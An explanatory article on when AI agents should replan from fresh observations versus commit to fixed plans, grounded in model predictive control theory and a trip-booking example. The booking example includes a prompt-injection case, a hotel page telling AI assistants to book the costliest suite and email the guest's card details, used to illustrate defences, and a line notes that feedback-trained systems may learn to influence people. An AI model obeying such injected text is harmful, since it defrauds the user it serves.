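# Replanning from fresh observations versus committing to fixed plans in AI agents

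## Plans, observations and replanning: the basic terms

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human help. Its builders must decide how much it should plan in advance. The agent can make a plan at the start and follow it to the end, or it can keep checking its situation and revise the plan as it goes. Control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and run chemical plants, have studied this choice for decades in their work on model predictive control (MPC), a method that recomputes the plan at every step. People who build agents from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face the same choice and disagree about it.

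### Agents and plans

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and runs it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, defines agents similarly and distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance and the model only carries them out.

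The software around the model is called the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, distinguishes the harness from the agent itself. A developer can write a rule about when to replan into the harness as ordinary code ("make a new plan if a tool returns an error") or leave the decision to the model.

A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent has chosen but not yet carried out. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) study agents that look things up in databases and documents. They write a plan as P = (a₁, …, a_T), where each a is one tool call and T is the number of calls. The plans in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) are coarser. They consist of sub-tasks, such as taking the lettuce out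 of the fridge, which a separate program turns into arm movements. Because a "step" can be a single mouse click or several minutes of work, a claim that an agent should replan every five steps means little without knowing the size of a step.

### Open loop, closed loop and receding horizon

Open-loop execution means carrying out planned actions without using any observation made after fixing the plan, as a toaster on a timer does. Closed-loop execution means choosing each action using the latest observation, as a thermostat does. The terms come from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a standard textbook on feedback, defines a loop as closed when two systems form a cycle in which each influences the other, and open when something breaks the cycle. According to the same page, feedback can make a system unstable if engineers use it badly, and it lets sensor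 noise affect the system's behaviour.

For a language-model agent, the difference lies in what the model has in front of it when it picks an action. Otani and colleagues' notation makes this exact. In the closed-loop case, the action at step t depends on the user's request q and on everything the agent has done and seen so far:

aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model and o₁ is the observation returned by action a₁. In the open-loop case, the model produces the whole plan from the request alone, P ~ π(q), without using any observations. HuggingGPT uses a language model to divide a request among other AI models. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), it plans in this open-loop way, fixing the full sequence of tasks from the initial request and not revising it.

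Receding-horizon replanning lies between open-loop and closed-loop execution. The agent plans several steps ahead, executes only the first few, then observes and plans again. In the version that *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) describes, a robot plans H actions, runs the first h open loop, without new observations, and discards the remaining H − h when it replans. If h is 1, the behaviour is closed loop, even though each plan is an open-loop plan. *FICO* (2025), a study of route-finding for many moving agents at once, points out that any open-loop planner can run this way, but must solve the whole problem again at each step.

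Usage varies, so it helps to check how a source defines these terms. Wang and colleagues call a planner closed-loop if it ever makes a second plan from updated information, which includes an agent that observes and replans only once in twenty steps. By the stricter definition above, that agent runs open loop most of the time.

Even an agent that replans from fresh observations can choose badly if it scores only fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage, with a long safe route as the alternative. A planner that scores fixed sequences compares "enter, then left" with "enter, then right", finds that either may run into the obstacle, and may well choose the long route. It then never gets close enough to see which passage was open. A planner that can score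 "enter, then take whichever passage is open" may rightly prefer the short route. Similarly, the higher price of a refundable air ticket makes sense only to a planner that considers the chance to change course later.

### The prediction horizon and the execution horizon

A receding-horizon agent has a prediction horizon, the number of steps each plan covers, and an execution horizon, the number of those steps the agent carries out before replanning. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, a study of robots that handle moving objects, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) write these as H and s, with s no larger than H. They note that the two together determine how old the observation behind an action can be. An agent with an execution horizon of ten takes its tenth action on an observation nine steps old, or older if the world kept moving while the model computed the plan.

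π₀, a model that controls robots, plans 50 actions at a time, which covers 2.5 seconds on a robot that takes 20 actions a second and one second on a robot that takes 50. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that π₀ replans before finishing the plan, after 16 actions (0.8 seconds) on the slower robot and after 25 (half a second) on the faster one.

| Way of running the agent | Prediction horizon | Execution horizon |
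|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 1 | 1 |
| MPC in its standard form | several steps | 1 |
| π₀ at 20 actions a second | 50 | 16 |
| Full plan, new plan only after a failure | the rest of the task | until a step fails |
| Pure open loop | the whole task | the whole task |

People often conflate the number of steps an agent plans with the number it executes before replanning. Otani and colleagues use "planning horizon" for the number of steps an agent plans before it executes anything, and compare single-step planners with full-horizon ones. That suits their comparison but leaves no term for an agent that plans twenty steps and executes one. Wang and colleagues call the number of steps planned the "planning horizon" and the number executed the "control horizon". However, control textbooks also use "control horizon" for the length of the planned sequence, which is nearly the opposite.

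Two further senses of "horizon" are unrelated to how often an agent observes its environment. Chen and colleagues use a task's "horizon" to mean the number of steps it requires. In the measurement literature they survey, an agent's "time horizon" measures its capability as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a fixed success rate.

### An agent books a trip

Suppose a user in Los Angeles asks an agent to arrange a trip to Boston, flying out in the daytime on the 12th and back on the 14th, with a hotel near the office. The agent searches and makes a plan: pay for the nine o'clock flight, pay for the return flight, read the hotel's page, reserve a room for two nights, and email the itinerary. Before it pays for anything, the nine o'clock flight sells out. The user then writes that the meeting has moved and the outward flight should be on the 13th. Later, the agent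 opens the hotel's page and finds a line telling AI assistants to reserve the most expensive suite and send the guest's card details to an email address.

An agent running open loop would try to buy a seat that no longer exists, ignore the error, and reserve a room for the wrong nights. It would also ignore the line on the hotel's page. An agent that treats every new piece of text as a reason to change course would handle the flight and the date well, but it would also follow the line on the hotel's page and hand over the card details.

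The sold-out flight is a fact about the world, so only the plan has to change, not the goal. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) observe in *Revisable by Design* that classical research on plan repair worked in this setting, where the environment changes while the objective stays fixed.

The new date is information about what the user wants. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides such information into additions (nonstop flights only), revisions (the 13th, not the 12th) and retractions (no hotel, because a friend has a spare room). *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a conditional type. For example, a user who has ruled out overnight flights might now accept them if daytime flights cost more than $150 extra. The agent must look up the fares before it can apply this condition, so it needs information about both the user's wishes and current fares.

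The line on the hotel's page is hostile input, an instance of prompt injection, which means text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Bad input also includes honest mistakes, such as a page that lists last year's shuttle times or a user who types 31 for 13. It comes from the same sources as good input, either among the facts about the world, like a wrong price, or among the user's wishes, like a typing error. The injected line comes from the outside world but is written to look like a message from the user.

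They differ in their feedback channel, the route by which observations or human judgements reach the agent and change what it does. The trip has two channels, tool results and the user's messages. Zhai and colleagues record these as separate types of event, "observation" and "injection" (here a message from the user, not an attack), and stress that the user alone controls when the messages come. The model, however, receives both as text. OpenAI describes the danger as treating an untrusted instruction as authoritative, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, recommends taking instructions only from people entitled to give them and trusting information only as far as its source deserves. Under that rule, the agent can use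 the check-in time on the hotel's page if the site is reliable, but it should not take instructions from the page about what to buy.

### Why facts and wishes can call for different schedules

Re-anchoring means going back to a person, or to their stated instructions, to check or update what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, requires the agent to list the details of a booking change and get an explicit yes before making it. Similar airline instructions in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) require the agent to check both the facts and the customer's wishes. The agent must look up the itinerary, fare conditions, availability and full cost, ask the customer about any missing preferences, and commit only the change the customer has approved.

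An agent can check outside information and ask the user questions at different frequencies. Checking whether a flight has seats takes a moment and bothers nobody. Asking the user takes up their attention, and the reply may come hours later, after the fare has gone up.

Agents also discover these errors in different ways. If an agent tries to buy a seat that is no longer available, the airline's system refuses the payment, and an agent that reads the refusal learns of its mistake at once. If the agent buys an available seat on the wrong day, the payment goes through and the agent gets no warning. An agent can look up a fare at any time, but it can't learn that the user has changed their mind until the user mentions it or the agent asks.

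Zhai and colleagues classify an agent's actions by how fully it can undo them. Searching for flights changes nothing, and creating a file is reversible because the agent can delete it. A booked ticket is "compensable" because the agent can cancel it for a fee, while a settled payment may be impossible to reverse. If the user changes the travel date before the agent has paid for anything, the agent only has to search again. Once it has paid, it also owes a cancellation fee on the flight and perhaps another on the hotel. This is a reason to re-anchor before the next step that is hard to undo, rather than at fixed intervals.

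A person's reply may also depend on which options the agent shows and in what order, whereas the number of free seats stays the same however the agent words its query.

For the Boston trip, it would be reasonable to check fares before every payment and to consult the user once, just before the money goes out. In other jobs, such as drawing up a wedding seating plan, the agent has more reason to keep consulting the users than to keep checking its surroundings, because the room never changes but the couple may change their minds every evening.

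### Three positions on when to replan

Some researchers and developers hold that an agent should replan after every observation, because the latest observation is the best guide to the next action. Others would fix the plan in advance, because a fixed plan is cheaper to run, easier to inspect and harder to hijack. In the strict version of this design, known as plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside data. A third group would have the agent keep its plan until a trigger is met. A trigger is a rule for when to replan, such as "a step has failed" or "the fare has risen by a tenth". Wang and colleagues found that most language-model planners for robots replan either after every action or only when an action fails, and that the papers describing them do not justify the choice.

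Advocates of replanning and advocates of fixed plans disagree on questions that experiments can mostly settle. One is whether a small error fades or grows while the agent is not observing. Another is whether replanning from a fresh observation produces a better plan or just a different one, and whether the improvement justifies the extra computation. They also disagree about whether a trigger for replanning can catch failures that produce no error message, such as booking a valid ticket for the wrong day, and whether an agent can use facts from a web page without also following instructions in it. The remaining disagreements concern people: how often an agent can ask them what they want before they stop reading the question, and whether a system that receives a lot of human feedback learns to influence the people who give it.

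## What model predictive control proves about replanning at every step

Control engineers have worked out when a controller that replans at every step using model predictive control (MPC) does at least as well as one that follows an old plan. They have also found simple systems in which a controller that replans at every step, from perfect observations, makes matters steadily worse. Engineers developed MPC in the late 1970s for industrial processes in which many variables interact and the equipment has hard limits. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s.

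### The problem an MPC controller solves

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a standard textbook, describe a system by its state x, a list of numbers such as the temperature and liquid level in a reactor. The controller chooses an action u, such as a valve setting, and the system moves to its next state according to a known rule, the dynamics:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

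Each step has a stage cost ℓ(x, u), which is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it and the effort of the action. By convention the target is x = 0. A plan of N actions also has a terminal cost V_f, a value placed on the state in which the plan ends, standing in for everything after it. The total cost of a plan that starts at x is

V_N(x, plan) = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V_f(x(N)), with x(0) = x

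The plan must also respect constraints. Some are physical limits on the actions, such as how far a valve can open. Others are limits the engineer sets on the state, such as a maximum temperature. Finally, the plan must end inside a terminal set X_f, a region around the target where the engineer already knows a safe way to continue.

At each step the controller measures x, finds the cheapest plan of N actions that satisfies the constraints, and applies only the first.

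### An error that doubles

The effect of the horizon is easiest to see in a system with one variable:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with stage cost x² + u²

Without control, the error x doubles at every step. The controller can counteract this growth with an input u, but the objective penalizes u as well as x. Suppose the controller measures x perfectly, knows the dynamics exactly, and replans at every step with no terminal cost.

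With a horizon of one step, the plan's cost is x² + u². The controller can't change the current error x, so it minimizes the cost by setting u = 0, which means doing nothing. The error doubles, and at the next step the controller does nothing again.

With a horizon of two steps, the second action comes too late to affect any error included in the plan, so it is zero. The first action has to minimise u² + (2x + u)², which gives u = −x and leaves the next error at 2x − x = x. Every plan consists of one push followed by no action, but the controller replans before the second step and pushes again, so the error stays at x.

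For longer horizons, it is simplest to work backwards. Suppose that the cheapest way to handle the steps after the next action costs P times the square of the error at that point. The next action then has to minimise u² + P(2x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = −2Px/(1 + P), so that the next error is 2x/(1 + P)

Adding the current step raises the coefficient from P to 1 + 4P/(1 + P). Starting from zero, P takes the values 0, 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on. A controller with a horizon of three steps has P = 3 when it chooses its first action, so it halves the error at each step. As the horizon grows, P approaches 2 + √5, or about 4.236, and each step multiplies the error by 0.382. Rawlings and colleagues derive this calculation, called the Riccati iteration, for systems with any number of variables.

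The table shows what happens to a starting error of 10.

| Controller | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1, replanning every step | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Horizon 2, replanning every step | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Horizon 3, replanning every step | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Horizon 3, carrying out the whole plan | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Horizon 1 with terminal cost 4.236x² | 10 | 3.82 | 1.46 | 0.56 |
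| Infinite horizon, fixed plan | 10 | 3.82 | 1.46 | 0.56 |

In the first two rows, the controller fails despite having perfect, up-to-date information, because its short-sighted objective function leaves out most of the consequences of its actions.

The third and fourth rows show that replanning helps even without new information. The three-step plan pushes hard at first, then less, then not at all, because nothing after its third action counts. A controller that carries out the whole plan ends up back where it started. Replanning after each step avoids this by using only the first action of each plan. Over the long run, its total cost is about 433, against a minimum possible 424.

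Model predictive control can destabilise even a system that, unlike the doubling system, would settle by itself. Rawlings and colleagues give an example with two variables. With a horizon of five steps, the error eventually grows by about 31% per step. With seven steps it shrinks by about 1% per step, and with an infinite horizon by about a third. The stage cost mostly penalises a combination of the two variables, which the short-horizon controller keeps small while both variables grow. Rudolf Kalman, one of the founders of modern control theory, warned in 1960 that engineers were wrong to assume an optimal controller must be stable.

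### What the terminal cost and terminal set do

An engineer can repair the one-step controller without lengthening its horizon by setting its terminal cost to 4.236x². The controller then minimises u² + 4.236(2x + u)², which gives u = −1.618x, the same action an infinite-horizon controller would choose. The two match because the terminal cost accounts for all the costs that come after the single step.

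For most systems nobody can calculate that number exactly, but an approximation is enough if it meets a condition. From every state x in the terminal set, there must be a permitted action u that keeps the state in the set and satisfies

V_f(f(x, u)) ≤ V_f(x) − ℓ(x, u)

In words, the terminal cost must fall by at least the cost of the step. In the doubling example, any terminal cost of 4.236x² or more passes this test and any smaller one fails. Overestimating the trouble beyond the end of the plan is therefore safe. An underestimate may still work (3x² halves the error, as a horizon of three does), but the condition no longer guarantees it. For the agent booking a trip to Boston, the terminal cost would be an estimate of how hard the rest of the trip is to arrange after the planned steps. It should be high if the agent has paid for a flight and Boston has no hotel rooms left. In some training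 schemes, a person's approval of the next step replaces this estimate.

The terminal set matters once there are limits. Suppose that in the doubling example the action can't exceed 10 in either direction and the error must stay within 15. Once the error passes 10, it grows despite even the strongest push. An error of 11, for example, becomes 22 − 10 = 12. If the error starts at 6, a one-step controller with no terminal cost or terminal set does nothing, and the error doubles to 12. The controller then pushes with −9, just enough to limit the error to 15. Although it has obeyed every constraint so far, no permitted action can keep the error within the limit at the next step.

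Requiring every plan to end in a terminal set prevents this. The set of errors no larger than 6 works, because for those errors the action −1.618x stays within the limit of 10 and shrinks the error. With this requirement, a one-step controller has a legal plan from any error up to 8, a two-step controller from any error up to 9, and a three-step controller from any error up to 9.5. A controller that has a legal plan at the start will have one at every later step, a property engineers call recursive feasibility.

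A controller can also be stable without a terminal set. Rawlings and colleagues describe a method that drops the set and multiplies the terminal cost by a large enough factor, though it works only from a limited range of starting states. For some systems, such as the one in the doubling example, a long enough horizon is sufficient by itself.

### Why the cost falls at every step

*Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) is the usual reference for the stability proof, and the textbook by Rawlings and colleagues gives it in full. The proof compares each new plan with what remains of the old one.

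Suppose the system is at state x and the controller's best plan is u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1), which leads through the states x(1), x(2), …, x(N), with x(N) in the terminal set. The controller applies u(0). If the model is right, the system is now at x(1).

Before searching for a new plan, the controller can build a legal one from the old plan. The remaining actions, u(1), …, u(N−1), are one short of a full plan, so it appends the safe action that the terminal condition guarantees at x(N). The first N − 1 actions pass through states that the old plan already checked, and the added action keeps the state in the terminal set. This establishes recursive feasibility, meaning that a legal plan at one step guarantees that one exists at the next.

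The extended tail costs the same as the old plan with three changes. It no longer includes the first step, which saves ℓ(x, u(0)). It includes one more step at the end, and it has a new terminal cost in place of the old one. By the terminal condition, the last two changes together never add to the cost. So the extended tail costs at most the old plan's cost minus ℓ(x, u(0)). The best new plan can only be as cheap or cheaper, and therefore

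V⁰(x(1)) ≤ V⁰(x) − ℓ(x, u(0))

where V⁰ is the cost of the best plan from a given state. Away from the target the stage cost is positive, so V⁰ falls at every step. It can't fall below zero, so the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and the state must approach the target.

A quantity that behaves this way is called a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Rawlings and colleagues compare it to the energy of a mechanical system with friction. A marble rolling in a bowl may take a complicated path, but friction keeps reducing its energy, so it must come to rest at the bottom. Likewise, we can know where an MPC controller ends up without tracing its path.

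In the doubling example with the terminal cost, V⁰ falls from 424 to 62 after one step, and the difference of 362 is that step's stage cost. Without the terminal cost, the argument fails. The two-step controller's plan from an error x costs 3x², but its extended tail, which rests for two steps, costs 5x². The old plan therefore gives no reason to expect progress, and the controller doesn't make any.

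Summing the inequality over all steps bounds the controller's total cost. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022) explain in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* that this total never exceeds the cost of the controller's first plan. They also point out that an unexpected disturbance can leave the controller without a plan that satisfies its constraints, so practical systems need a separate way to handle this.

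### With a perfect model, replanning changes nothing

The last two rows of the table are identical, although one controller plans one step ahead with the right terminal cost and replans at every step, while the other plans the whole future once and takes no further observations.

If a plan is the best from x over an infinite horizon, its tail must be the best plan from x(1), because swapping in a better tail would improve the whole plan. A controller that observes x(1) and replans will therefore find the plan it already has, or another of equal cost if there is a tie. Rawlings and colleagues say that feedback is unnecessary in principle when the state is known and there are no disturbances or model errors.

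With a finite horizon, replanning and following a fixed plan can differ, as in the third and fourth rows. The replanning controller always looks three steps ahead, whereas the fixed plan has three steps left, then two, then one. The right terminal cost also removes this difference, because it accounts for the steps beyond the horizon.

If a language-model agent does better when it replans, the reason may be that new observations corrected errors in its model, or that replanning kept it from reaching the bad endings of its plans. A better estimate of what comes after the plan would fix the bad endings without any extra observations.

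### A good enough plan is enough

The proof so far assumes that the controller finds the best plan at each step. This is unrealistic for complicated systems, because the problem may have many local optima and the controller may have only milliseconds to solve it. Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings showed in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* (1999) that stability does not require the best plan.

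The proof uses the plan's optimality only once, to conclude that the new plan costs no more than the extended tail of the old one. A controller can ensure this without finding the optimal plan. It computes the extended tail, searches for a lower-cost plan in the time available, and uses the tail if it finds none. The cost still falls by at least ℓ(x, u(0)) at every step.

Rawlings and colleagues add two refinements. First, near the target, the controller must not keep a plan that costs more than following the safe terminal actions. Otherwise it could be exactly at the target and still leave it for no reason. Second, the Lyapunov function has to cover the state and the current plan together, because the same state can go with many different plans and the cost no longer depends on the state alone. The old plan in effect becomes part of the controller's memory, and the guarantee depends on it.

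A controller that throws away its old plan can fail even when each new plan is reasonably good, as the doubling example shows. Suppose the one-step controller with terminal cost 4.236x² picks u = −0.72x every time. Each plan has a cost of 8.46x², just under twice the minimum, but the error grows by 28% at every step. If the error starts at 10, the first plan has a cost of 846, and the error after one step is 12.8. From there, the safe continuation has a cost of 694, while a fresh plan of the same quality has a cost of 1,386. A controller that compared the two would reject the fresh plan and start to recover. In this example, plans within about 47% of the minimum cost would be safe without any comparison, but the threshold differs from system to system, and for most systems nobody knows it.

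Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, study controllers that keep a running plan and improve it a little at each step instead of solving the problem afresh. Engineers have used a popular version, which makes one improvement per step, on engines, cranes, race cars and wind turbines. Liao-McPherson and colleagues prove that the system reaches its target and the running plan approaches the best one if the system starts close enough to the target and the first plan is accurate enough. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, prove that the error of a suboptimal controller can shrink exponentially, and that this still holds when disturbances and measurement errors are small enough.

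### What a language-model agent lacks

An agent built on a language model can replan at every step as easily as an MPC controller can, but it usually doesn't meet the assumptions the proof requires.

The first line of the proof assumes known dynamics, because the system must arrive at x(1) as planned. An agent that clicks "reserve" has no formula for what the website will do. *From Shadow to Light* (2025), a review of control methods for robots and vehicles, notes that a language model can write a coherent plan with no guarantee that the robot can carry it out. One impossible step may then make the whole sequence fail. The review recommends checking feasibility before execution, as an MPC controller does with its constraints.

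The proof also assumes that the state is measured. Rawlings and colleagues concede that the full state is rarely known in practice, but an engineer can usually list the variables that matter and estimate the missing ones from sensor readings. This is harder for the trip-booking agent, because the web page it sees may be out of date and the variables that matter include the user's unstated preferences.

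The most awkward assumption is that the cost function ℓ stays fixed. News about the world updates x, but news about what the user wants changes ℓ, which the proof uses to compare the old plan with the new one. When the user moves the Boston trip from the 12th to the 13th, the tail of the old plan may be worthless, and V⁰ can jump up. The argument can start again from the new goal, and if the user rarely changes their mind, the agent has time to make progress in between. If the goal changes faster than the agent can approach it, the theorem gives no guarantee. Rawlings and colleagues extend the theory to targets that move over time, but the controller has to know the schedule in advance.

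One way around these problems is to have the language model choose the goals and an ordinary controller choose the actions. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, reports that the controller then keeps its guarantees, which are weakest when the model issues actions directly. The survey also finds that, even with this arrangement, researchers have hardly analysed how stability is affected when the model keeps changing the targets or constraints.

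### LLMPC, an attempt to carry the method over

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to treat language-model planning as a form of MPC. *When control meets large language models* (2026), another survey, likens an agent's search for a plan to minimising a cost over a finite horizon. Maher's *LLMPC* (2025) presents a working method in which the language model proposes several plans, a program simulates each one and calculates its cost, and the agent carries out part of the lowest-cost plan before replanning.

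Maher first tried this on a weight attached to a spring. The controller had to move the weight to a new position and leave it at rest there. It planned three steps at a time and executed two before replanning. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, proposed five plans at each replan, and the weight reached its target. For a range of starting states, Maher then compared the cost of the chosen plans with the exact minimum. With a single proposal, the cost averaged 8.21 times the minimum. It fell to 2.89 times with five proposals, 1.42 with ten and 1.30 with fifteen.

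These numbers show that a language model can replace the optimiser if it gets enough attempts and something else scores them. But the scoring program had the exact dynamics, cost function and state, so the experiment relaxed only the requirement of optimality, which Scokaert and colleagues had already shown to be unnecessary. Maher also chose the best of the new proposals without considering the tail of the old plan, so the suboptimal guarantee doesn't apply. Including the tail would take one extra simulation per replan, but the method would still need a terminal cost that meets the condition. The spring's cost function penalises the final position and speed, but Maher does not check whether the penalty is large enough.

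Maher's other two tests are closer to what people want from agents. In one, the model had to arrange a trip through several cities, given the length of each stay and the available flights. A program listed the constraints that each proposed itinerary broke, and the model tried again. GPT-4o solved 14.5% of the problems in one attempt, 36.3% with three rounds, and 44.6% with seven. In the other, the model had to schedule meetings with friends around a city. It succeeded 52.5% of the time in one attempt, 59.5% with fifteen rounds, and 67% with nine rounds of three proposals each.

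The gains are large, particularly for the trips, although one side gets many more attempts. But they measure the value of a reliable checker. The world doesn't change between rounds, so no flight sells out, for example, and the feedback concerns mistakes in the itinerary, all of which the model could in principle have found from the original request. The agent is improving an open-loop plan before carrying it out, which is useful and which an agent that commits to its plan in advance could also do.

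Maher left for future work the case where the agent must learn its cost function and its model of what each action does. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) addresses part of this problem. At each step, its agent evaluates several candidate actions using a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. The method borrows from a variant of MPC that samples many possible paths and gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs. An engineer no longer has to write down the dynamics, but the stability proof applies only if the world model's predictions are correct.

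## When the model, the measurements or the timing are wrong

The stability proof assumes exact measurements and a correct model. In practice, sensors drift and pipes leak, so a controller always works with small errors. Whether these errors stay small depends on the system and on how the controller responds to what it observes.

Suppose a disturbance in the doubling example leaves an error of 0.01 that the controller doesn't detect. If the controller carries out ten steps of a plan without taking new measurements, the error grows to 10.24. Because actions are limited to 10, even the largest one can no longer correct it. In a system that halves errors at each step, the same error would shrink to about 0.00001 over ten steps, and new measurements would have made almost no difference.

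Feedback can make errors shrink in a system where they would otherwise grow. A controller that measures the error x at every step and applies a correction of −1.618x leaves 38.2% of the error each time. If a new disturbance of up to 0.01 arrives at every step, the error eventually stays below about 0.016.

### Why small errors usually stay small

Most MPC controllers plan as if there were no disturbances. They are inherently robust if they tolerate small ones anyway. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, a set of lecture slides, defines this through a bound on the distance from the target after k steps:

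|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The β term depends on the starting point and fades with time. The γ term depends on the size of the disturbances and is zero if there are none. In the doubling example with full feedback, β is 0.382ᵏ|x(0)| and γ is 1.618 times the largest disturbance. Rawlings adds that every control system fails if the disturbance is large enough, citing the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

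Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, prove that a wide class of controllers has this property. Their proof reuses the extended tail of the old plan. After a small disturbance, the system is near the predicted state x(1) but not at it. The tail, started from there, ends near where it would have ended. Because the safe terminal action pulls even states on the edge of the terminal set into its interior, there is some room to spare, and a small enough shift can't push the end of the plan outside. The tail is therefore still legal and costs only slightly more than before:

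V⁰(new state) ≤ V⁰(x) − ℓ(x, u) + (a term that grows with the disturbance)

Far from the target, the stage cost ℓ outweighs the added term, so the cost keeps falling. Near the target, the two balance and the system stays nearby. Like the earlier result by Pannocchia and colleagues, this one covers measurement errors and suboptimal plans.

The theorem proves that disturbances up to some size are tolerable, but it does not give that size. It also assumes that the state has no hard limits, because a disturbance can make violating them unavoidable. Allan and colleagues replace such limits with penalties.

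A wrong model can do less harm than an outside disturbance, because the mistake it causes may shrink along with the state. If the error in the doubling example really grows by a factor of 2.3 per step, the controller designed for 2 leaves 2.3x − 1.618x = 0.682x, so the error still goes to zero, but more slowly. Control theorists call this robust stability, and here it lasts until the true factor reaches 2.618. If the factor really is 2 but the model overlooks a constant push of 0.01 per step, the error settles at 0.016 until an engineer adds an estimate of the push to the model.

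### Controllers with no robustness at all

Some MPC controllers satisfy the stability proof and still fail under any disturbance, however small. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) collects several cases. Andrew Teel, a co-author, published a particularly simple one the same year. According to Rawlings, Teel's examples prompted the study of inherent robustness.

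Teel's system has two variables and an action u between −1 and 1:

x₁ becomes x₁(1 − u), and x₂ becomes |x|u

Here |x| is the distance from the target, √(x₁² + x₂²). The controller plans two steps ahead, and every plan must end exactly at the target (0, 0). If x₁ is not zero, the only plan that does this is u = 1, which sets x₁ to 0 and x₂ to |x|, followed by u = 0, which sets x₂ to 0. If x₁ is already zero, the best action is u = 0. From (3, 4), the system goes to (0, 5) and then to (0, 0).

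Suppose that a disturbance adds 0.01 to both variables at every step. The first action takes the system to (0.01, 5.01) instead of (0, 5). Since x₁ isn't zero, the controller makes a new two-step plan and again starts with u = 1, which leads to about (0.01, 5.02). Each plan is meant to reach the target in two steps, but the controller takes only the first step before replanning. After 100 steps x₂ is about 6, and it keeps growing without limit, though more slowly if the disturbance is smaller.

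A controller that carried out both steps before measuring again would do far better. It would go from (3, 4) to (0.01, 5.01), then to (0.02, 0.01), and would stay within about 0.034 of the target after that.

The failure comes from requiring the plan to end at a single point. After any disturbance to x₁, the rest of the old plan misses that point, and the controller has to make a new plan. The lowest possible cost also jumps. With a stage cost of x₁² + x₂² + u², it is 25 at (0, 5) and 51 at (0.01, 5), so a disturbance of 0.01 can undo a whole step of progress. A longer horizon helps. From (0.01, 5), a controller that plans three steps can remove x₂ first and correct x₁ afterwards, for a cost of about 26. It chooses an action close to zero and lands next to the target.

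An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces such failures to limits on the state and to terminal constraints combined with short horizons. The failures can't occur in linear systems with convex constraints, meaning limits that enclose a region without holes or dents. The doubling example meets these conditions, but a robot that has to avoid an obstacle does not.

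A controller can be robust even when the best action or the best cost jumps. Allan and colleagues give an example in which both jump, but the controller is still robust because the old plan remains available as a fallback.

Köhler and Zeilinger remove the jump itself. Their controller may plan from a state slightly different from the one it measured, with a penalty that grows with the difference. In Teel's example, such a controller at (0.01, 5) could plan as if it were at (0, 5), incur a small penalty, and choose u = 0. Köhler and Zeilinger prove that their method tolerates disturbances of any size, though the basic version of the proof covers only systems that settle by themselves. The tradeoff is that the controller may temporarily break its limits on the state.

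### Switching between nearly equal plans

An obstacle often leaves two routes that are almost equally good, and measurement noise can then change which one the agent picks each time it replans. Suppose a robot stands at a long wall, halfway between two doors, each 20 metres away. It moves at one metre a second towards whichever door looks nearer. Its position sensor is wrong by just under a metre each time, in a random direction.

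Within a metre of the midpoint, the sensor error alone determines which way the robot goes. If the robot replans after every metre, its first move takes it far enough that no later reading can turn it back. If it replans every ten centimetres, it wanders back and forth and takes ten seconds on average to get a metre away. Replanning every centimetre raises the average to 100 seconds, because a random walk takes about n² steps to get n steps from its start. If an adversary chose the sensor errors, a robot that replans every ten centimetres might never get a metre away.

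The control theorist Eduardo Sontag proved in 1999 that if any controller can steer a system to its target, then one that samples slowly enough can bring the system as close as desired despite small measurement errors. The wait between readings must be long enough for the system to move further than the noise could account for. For a system like the doubling example, the wait also can't be too long, because unseen errors grow between readings.

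Another remedy is for the agent to keep taking frequent readings but switch only when the alternative looks better by a set margin. If the robot changes doors only when the other one looks at least two metres nearer, noise alone can't turn it round from the midpoint. It can still react if someone locks the door ahead. But it also misses real savings smaller than the margin.

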